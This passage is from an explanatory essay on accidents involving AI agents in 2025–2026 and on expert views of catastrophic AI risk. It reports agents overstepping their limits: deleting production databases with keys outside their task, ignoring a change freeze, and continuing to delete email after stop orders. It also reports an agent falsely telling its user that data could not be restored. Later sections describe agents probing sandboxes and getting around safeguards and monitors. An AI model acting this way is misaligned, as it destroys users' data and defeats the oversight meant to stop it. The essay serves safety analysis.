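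To delete the volume, the agent used an access key from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. He complained that every Railway key had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that keys with narrower powers existed, but admitted that the process for creating a key steered users towards the broadest kind. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect at once.

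After 30 hours, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. Crane treated the explanation as a confession that the agent had broken all its safety rules, but the rule against destructive commands, as the agent quoted it, covered only git, a program for tracking versions of code. Another rule did forbid guessing, but apparently nobody had explicitly told the agent not to delete a database. The deletion was therefore close to a pure side effect. A key limited to the staging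 environment would have prevented it, and a recent backup with another company would have made the damage minor.

### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, whose customers describe the program they want in plain English. He ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then received empty results from a database query and deleted the whole database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

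The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. However, he lost about 100 hours of working time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

The model's error was worse here than at PocketOS, because the instruction was explicit. But Replit's product could not enforce a freeze, so the eleven warnings were only text that the model was supposed to follow. Replit also used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the two databases and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

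The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's beginner's guide described how to restore a database, that Lemkin had not published his full instructions, and that "production" was too grand a word for a pet project. These doubts about how much the loss mattered are reasonable, but they don't excuse Replit for letting its agent delete live data during a freeze.

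### An instruction that got lost

Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar accident in February 2026. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* recounts that she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she ordered it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was running on. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the accident to *compaction*, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary when the session gets too long for the model to take in at once. The summary apparently left out the instruction to ask first.

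Yue had used a similar instruction in a pilot, according to Fortune (2026), but a fault that appears only in long sessions is easy to miss in a small trial. Compaction also doesn't explain why her later orders had no effect. This suggests another design fault, because a stop command shouldn't depend on the model to carry it out. Yue noticed the problem at once, so nearly all the delay was in stopping the agent.

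PC Gamer blamed a "rookie error". That is partly fair, since a program that only suggests deletions doesn't need permission to make them.

### Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times*

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's four sources said Kiro had determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

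Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfiguration that gave someone too much access. It called the interruption brief and said no customer had inquired about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user has configured it otherwise.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have caused the same outage, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which should help whichever account is more accurate.

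Amazon employees also told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, but Amazon says the claim of a second event at AWS is "entirely false".

### When a person takes the last step

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it, which gave Meta employees access for almost two hours to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The agent itself changed nothing on the affected systems. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

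Meta said that nobody mishandled user data and that the agent did nothing except answer a question, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). A spokesperson said the engineer who followed the agent's advice could have avoided the incident by making other checks. The Verge countered that a human expert might have tested the advice before sharing it.

Amazon's shopping website had a similar problem at about the same time. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. The second claim is plausible, but the first is odd because the mistake began with an AI tool's advice.

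Amazon's website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

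In both advice cases, a person stood between the agent and the system. This arrangement is often recommended for making agents safer, but it only works if the person checks what the agent proposes.

### Permissions as a cause

Every accident had several causes:

| Accident | Model error | Product design | Permissions | User error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | Guessed what a deletion would affect | Instant deletion, with backups in the same volume | A key for web addresses could delete all data | Kept the key within the agent's reach |
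| Replit | Broke the freeze and gave false advice on recovery | No way to enforce a freeze | Access to live data during development | Did not check where the live data was |
| AWS | Chose to delete the environment, if the newspaper's sources are right | Unclear, since Kiro asks first by default | Broader than Amazon expected | Misconfigured the access |
| Yue's inbox | Continued after orders to stop | Lost the instruction, and had no reliable remote stop | Could delete mail when the task was to suggest | Relied on a written instruction |
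| Meta's forum | Gave a wrong answer | Posted without approval | Could post to the whole forum | Followed the answer without enough checks |

In all four deletions, the agent had broader permissions than its task required. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if the model had made the same mistake. They would have helped less with the bad advice, because the employee at Meta followed it using their own access.

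Other reports from 2026 describe the same kind of accident, though with less detail. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 unlimited rights. The model mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted the files.

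The hardest loss to undo may be at a Swedish reality competition show, where an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of the entire upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent had access to the production server and that the loss came weeks before release.

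If permissions explain so much, these accidents may reveal little about AI. Amazon's defence comes close to this view. Tool makers can remove some dangerous options, a remedy that fits this view. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces that the database-tool company Prisma has made a version of its product with no command for resetting a database.

Railway's history suggests that the agent matters too. Railway's system had always obeyed authorised deletion commands immediately, and scripts had relied on this. But somebody had written each script's commands in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own, and Abdelwahab observes that what it does is less closely tied to what people ask of it. The excessive permission was already there, like the old feature on Knight's eighth server, and the agent used it in a way nobody had planned.

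Companies have reasons to leave permissions broad. Setting up a key with limited permissions takes effort, and each request for approval interrupts someone's work. Amazon's managers also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, which gives people more reason to use the tool than to restrict it. But the trade-off may be smaller than companies fear, since asking before continuing didn't seem to stop agents from finishing their work in tests by Qu and colleagues.

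Several of these products were early versions. Kiro had been on sale for about five months, and Lemkin said Replit's agent product was nine months old. This fits the first premise, but it doesn't show that older agents are safer, because hardly any agents were old enough to compare.

### What incident databases can measure

Collections of incidents make it easier to see that separate victims had the same problem. The AI Incident Database groups reports about each accident, and its entry on the AWS outage includes Amazon's reply, so readers can compare both accounts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in reporting many cases, but even half that number would show that the famous cases aren't isolated.

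Individual entries can be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" without mentioning that the data was recovered. Several articles about an accident may also depend on a single investigation. For instance, Gizmodo's article in the AWS entry retells the *Financial Times* story without independent confirmation.

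Whether an accident becomes known depends partly on who it affects. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all posted on X, and journalists spread their stories. A less prominent user, johanstivenrengifo, posted *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* on Railway's support forum. He wrote that he had asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted his database and a disk with about 400 megabytes of backups. The forum shows no replies. Abdelwahab says that this agent asks users to review destructive changes before it makes them, so the user may have approved the deletion without understanding it, or the safeguard may have failed.

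Incident databases count reported accidents but not how often agents are used, so they can't provide a failure rate. If all of Cyera's 188 cases happened in one year, and agents worldwide carried out a million tasks a day, there would be one known accident per 1.9 million tasks. If only one accident in a thousand became public, the true rate would be one per 1,900 tasks. A person who gives an agent ten tasks a day would then expect an accident about twice a year, instead of once in over 500 years. Both the number of tasks and the share of accidents that become public are guesses, and the databases don't measure either.

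The same gap makes it hard to tell whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has published no data that outsiders could check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a week and has four outages, one of them involving an agent. If agents took part in 800 of the changes, the changes made without them were 12 times as likely to cause an outage. If agents took part in only 50, the same four outages would mean that changes with agents were about six times as likely to cause one.

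### Heavy use, limited harm

There is no reliable count, but people clearly use agents far more often than they report accidents like these. The best-documented losses were mostly reversible within days and confined to one company and its customers. They were much smaller than the damage from the Knight and CrowdStrike accidents. Everyday use therefore supports only part of the modest conclusion, because a fault in a new agent can plainly be costly, but none of these accidents was widespread.

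The damage was limited partly because each agent's access ended at a boundary, such as a single customer's account or inbox. SaaStr notes that its own accident could have been far worse if database access had leaked between customers. If copies of a popular agent all failed in the same way, they could do damage inside many such boundaries at once. The accidents so far are no test of that, since each involved one agent making its own mistake.

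The enormous number of tasks completed without a catastrophe is weaker evidence against the strong conclusion than it seems. By the 3/n rule, if n tasks in a year produce no catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is 3/n per task. Over n tasks, that is three catastrophes a year, however large n is. Nobody thinks the true figure is near three, but the reasons for thinking so depend on what these agents can access, not on how many tasks they have completed.

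An agent with access to one company's bookings can't cause a global catastrophe. If it has a clean record, that is good evidence for letting it handle another company's bookings, and SaaStr recommends that agents earn wider access gradually like this. But the record isn't good evidence for letting an agent control a power grid, where the operating conditions are different and the same mistaken guess about what a command would affect could do far more harm.

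## Expert judgements on catastrophe and on ordinary safety engineering

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) is about preventing *severe harm*, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole. Shah and colleagues use the term *mistake* for harm that an AI system causes without realising it. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a blackout. They judge mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of most of the paper.

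This is the best argument against the strong conclusion, because it accepts that AI systems will have faults. It does little to weaken the modest conclusion, since a regional blackout is not severe harm in this sense. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm because waiting for it to happen before deciding how to prevent it would be too dangerous.

### What DeepMind counts as a mistake

Shah and colleagues classify harm partly by where the reason for it lies. They call it misalignment if the reason lies in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle have predicted the harm by examining them, even if the model could not have stated the reason. They call it a mistake if the reason lies in the model's surroundings and the harm happens over a short series of actions. Their example of a mistake is a model that jokes about death to a user without having been told that the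 user is at a funeral. They class harm that builds up slowly, through the behaviour of many people and systems, as a structural risk.

The maintenance agent's deletions were a mistake by this definition if the faulty code counts as part of the model's surroundings. OpenAI's reversed sign does not count as one, because Shah and colleagues list a wrong reward function among the causes of misalignment. DeepMind's reassurance therefore applies to missing information and faults in the code around a model, but not to training bugs that change the model's dispositions.

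Shah and colleagues are reassured mainly because a mistake involves no adversary looking for the weakest point in a company's defences. Testing and other standard engineering should therefore work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Such practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though Shah and colleagues admit that this is partly because they count only very serious harm as severe. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can withstand a deliberate attack should also withstand an accident. Settings in which a few actions could accidentally damage humanity are also rare.

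They make two exceptions. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. For instance, it might have created "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules) if scientists had not already warned about it. The second is military use, where competition could push armed forces to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. These exceptions closely match the pathogen and missile cases, in which harm would continue after the computers were turned off.

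Shah and colleagues suggest four remedies for mistakes by AI systems. One is to make the systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. But a more capable system may still lack information. In their example, doctors often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so a system that sees only the digital records may make bad decisions.

Another remedy is to keep AI out of settings with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers can also release systems in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do, or use a *shield*, which checks that each action is safe before it takes effect. One AI system for cooling data centres had a shield that kept the building within safe operating limits. But a shield needs a definition of "safe", such as a permitted range of temperatures,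 and engineers can't write one that lists every file a customer would miss.

### How well the claim holds

Defences against attackers are mostly designed to keep outsiders out, but a faulty agent already has access. The agent at PocketOS used a valid key, and CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million machines because their owners trusted the company to update them. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI model as an untrusted insider to guard against misalignment. Doing so also protects a company from mistakes, unlike defences that only keep hackers out.

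The comparison with human mistakes also has a weakness. Safeguards such as a second signature or occasional checks by a supervisor work partly because people act slowly and separately. The technician in the imaginary case would have reached four servers before the customer complained, and a thousand technicians would be unlikely to make the same error on the same morning. The record is also short for events as rare as an accidental nuclear war. By the 3/n rule, eighty years of nuclear weapons without one are compatible with a risk of nearly 4% a year.

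Shah and colleagues expect standard precautions to work for AI "as long as we continue to apply these", but in 2026 AI companies and their customers often did not apply them.

### The safeguards and their evidence

The most dependable safeguards limit what an agent can do, whatever it decides. An agent with *narrow permissions* has only the access its task requires, so it can't delete a database it has no key to. *Blocking outbound connections* restricts a computer to contacting approved addresses. A working block would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package on the real internet. But a test without a network reveals less about how a model behaves on one, and many everyday agents are useless offline.

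Somebody may configure the block wrongly, so testers also need to *check that the sandbox is sealed*. Just before each test, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact a machine outside, and the test starts only if the attempt fails. This check takes seconds and would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents in hacking tests. But it finds only the openings somebody thought to try. For example, OpenAI's agents contacted each other through an internal service they were meant to have.

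*Reversible actions* help with faults that do damage too quickly for anyone to stop them. The customer in the imaginary case complained after twenty minutes. If each deletion had taken effect an hour after the agent ordered it, the company could have cancelled them all without losing a file. Railway adopted this safeguard when it extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion. A delay doesn't help if nobody misses the file for months, and it can't undo the leak of a password.

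*Live monitoring* suits slower accidents. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but Mythos 5 was on the real internet for hours before it published anything. It also matters what the monitors look at. The UK AI Security Institute's staff looked at outgoing data, which did not include the excuse in the model's reasoning that Anthropic's monitors would have accepted.

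Instructions that state what is in scope are easy to add but unreliable. They helped in the paired tests by Qu and colleagues, but Replit's agent ignored such instructions, and a reminder to Mythos 5 worked only briefly.

*Staged release* limits how many systems a new fault can reach, and a company can apply the same caution to internal changes. Anthropic did so when it froze changes to its training environments for a month. Factories with quality problems ordinarily take this kind of step, though it was a large sacrifice for a company racing its competitors.

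Much of this evidence comes from hindsight. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can name a safeguard that would have stopped it, but nobody has counted the accidents that safeguard would have missed. In controlled comparisons, written limits and products that ask before acting each greatly reduced the rate of out-of-scope actions, but neither reliably brought it to zero.

### Faults that look for a way round

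Suppose a company has five safeguards, each of which independently misses one fault in ten. A random fault gets past all five one time in 100,000. An agent that tries again after each failure and keeps what it has gained after each success needs only about fifty attempts, ten per safeguard, and Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a single run.

Much therefore depends on the "no adversary" assumption, which failed in the worst incidents of 2026. In those incidents, an ordinary fault left a model unable to finish its task, and the model looked for another way. No person intended harm, but the model tried repeatedly, in different ways, to get past the defences.

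Shah and colleagues could fairly reply that a model which knowingly exceeds its limits is misaligned, and that they never thought ordinary engineering would be enough for misalignment. But then their reassurance about ordinary engineering applies only to agents that do not search for ways around obstacles, and the developers of an early version may not know whether it will. Shah and colleagues do say that their categories overlap and that mixed cases need precautions from each.

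Some safeguards hold up better than others against such an agent:

| Safeguard | Against a fault that strikes blindly | Against an agent that keeps searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Strong | Strong, unless other keys are within reach |
| Blocked outbound connections | Strong | Strong only if every route is closed |
| Check that the sandbox is sealed | Finds the openings it tries | Misses openings that nobody expected |
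| Reversible actions | Strong if someone notices in time | Weaker, since some routes may have no delay |
| Live monitoring | Good for slow faults | Good if it watches actions, poor if it trusts the agent's reasoning |
| Written limits | Helpful | Weak in long tasks |
| Staged release | Good for frequent faults | Uncertain, since the agent may meet its first serious obstacle late |

Such an agent still differs from a real enemy. Anthropic's research model was much more willing to give up when it could end a broken exercise without penalty, an option no attacker would accept. Giving an agent a legitimate way to stop is as ordinary as any safeguard in the table, and may remove much of the reason for the search.

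### Disasters born of incompetence

DeepMind's argument assumes that people will apply the safeguards competently. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, the March 2026 forum post mentioned earlier, Kendiukhov doubts this and argues that disasters born of incompetence deserve more study. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

That year's incidents partly support the post. Some of the best-funded companies in the world made elementary mistakes, such as leaving test connections open for months. But carelessness is common in every industry, and the good record on severe harm that DeepMind cites was achieved by fallible organisations. Kendiukhov's scenarios also end with AI defeating humanity, which presumably takes more than a bug. Incompetence makes damaging accidents more likely, but it contributes to a global catastrophe only if the careless organisation has connected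 the system to something that could cause one.

### Whether safety makes the eventual failure worse

All the views so far assume that safeguards help. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safeguards may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. A kind onlooker should refuse, because she would then fall farther.

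The argument about AI has the same structure. A safety failure will certainly happen eventually, and the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, a plausible argument for a conclusion that few people would accept, and ask readers to decide which premise to reject.

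Some invented numbers show how the argument can work. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of damage, the potential damage grows by a fraction g each year, and the chance of a first failure in any year is h. As long as (1 − h)(1 + g) is below 1, the expected damage from the first failure is

h / (1 − (1 − h)(1 + g))

If g is 10% and h is 20%, the first failure does about 1.7 units of damage on average. If a safety measure halves h to 10%, the average rises to 10 units, six times as much, even though each year is safer.

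The result depends on a very long time horizon, because half of those 10 units come from failures after the 69th year. Over the first ten years, the safety measure reduces the expected damage from the first failure from 1.2 units to 0.96. The calculation also ignores every failure after the first. If AI continues after each accident, the measure reduces the expected damage from all failures in those ten years from 3.2 units to 1.6.

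Cappelen and colleagues discuss the second problem using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because it now hits the town, but saving the village is still obviously right. They concede that the net effect of safety measures is complicated if later disasters will happen anyway. They answer that nobody can be sure those disasters will happen, and that an AI industry that looks safe may attract more money and reach the worst disaster sooner.

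They are less willing to give up the premise that failure is certain. They dispute the optimistic view that safety will improve faster than danger grows, arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and devices and that near-perfection gets harder at every step. Hitting a target a tenth the size of a dartboard's bullseye, for example, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage requires no such precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse would be enough for failure, and a later lapse would be worse.

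Another reply is *mitigation*, which means accepting that failures will happen and limiting the harm, as a mat does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, but they doubt that it could contain a very powerful AI, and suspect that it too would delay failures or encourage faster development. They also exempt safety measures that don't make the thing itself more dangerous, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

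Most safeguards against bugs limit damage without making the AI system more capable. A backup doesn't make a maintenance agent more powerful, and narrow permissions reduce its reach. The argument that safeguards can increase risk applies better to the reassurance they give. A company with a good safety record may give its agents control of more servers, and eventually of a power grid.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong were divided over *AI Safety*. One, who works on alignment methods, accepted that the criticism applied to their work. Another objected that the main safety measure people are calling for is to pause or halt AI development. This objection is strong, because a pause would stop AI from becoming more powerful.

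### Small accidents as warnings

If a short fall persuades the climber to give up or buy a rope, it may save her life. On this view, the small accidents of 2025 and 2026 were useful. Cappelen and colleagues consider a related argument, that a serious first failure teaches more than a trivial one. They reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that human organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They also admit that they have no decisive argument against the hope that one bad failure would end all climbing.

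The experts define a "failure" as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. None of the accidents with AI agents meets that definition, so the lessons from them have come with far less harm. Some companies did learn from these accidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Replit began separating test data from live data.

But the lesson did not spread widely. Nine months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, another company's agent did much the same at PocketOS. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for seven months, so nobody could learn from it during that time.

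The value of warnings depends on how often people act on them. Suppose a type of fault causes ten small accidents before it causes a large one. If each small accident has a 20% chance of leading to a lasting repair, the fault remains after all ten 11% of the time. If each has only a 5% chance, the fault remains 60% of the time. Publishing accident reports can raise the chance of repair, since every company with the same fault can then fix it. Warnings don't help with a fault whose first accident is the large one, such as a slowdown that begins only when an agent is running almost everywhere.

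### What 272 experts estimated

Neither DeepMind nor Cappelen and colleagues give a probability of catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries for estimates of 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

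For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no further precautions against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations"). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or power failures across several countries.

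None of the 24 items is simply "bugs". The nearest is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to work reliably under varying conditions. "Multi-agent risks" includes failures that cascade from one agent to another. Several other items overlap with malfunction:

| Item | Connection with malfunction | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
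| Dangerous capabilities | Includes harm from a failure in the system | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | Includes the results of faulty rewards | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Rivals release unsafe, error-prone systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | The closest match | at least 5% | at least 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | Includes cascading failures | at least 5% | at least 5% |

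The lower limit of 5% applies to all 24 items, and for 18 of them the estimate under business as usual was at least 10%. Neither of the two nearest items was among the five most severe or the five that experts most often named as a top concern, which agrees with DeepMind's ranking of mistakes below other dangers. Even so, a 5% chance of catastrophe over five years is far from negligible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over the same period as intolerable.

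The experts' comments help explain the estimates. One expected brittle AI systems to cause mostly substantial rather than catastrophic harm, such as bad decisions in healthcare or finance, but thought catastrophe possible if they supported critical infrastructure or defence without a fallback. That expert thought stress testing and fail-safe design would reduce the risk considerably. Another described a coding agent that had deleted a table from a live database, which might cost a small company thousands of dollars, and imagined the "mayhem" if the same happened to air passengers' records. A third feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find a fault.

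These numbers are poor estimates of how likely the strong conclusion is to be true, because the study's definition of "catastrophic" includes some outcomes that belong to the modest conclusion. A loss of $100 billion, for example, is about 217 times what Knight Capital lost, but the world could recover from it. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, around 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

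A few worried people can also raise an average substantially. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9%. The panel may have contained a larger share of worried people than the field does, since some experts nominated themselves and each rated only risks in their own areas. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

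Readers also can't simply combine the 24 estimates. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same events accounted for all the estimates, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

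The study is also of little use for judging the ordinary safeguards. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined sealed sandboxes while another imagined an international treaty. The last round closed in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic had found any of its own incidents.
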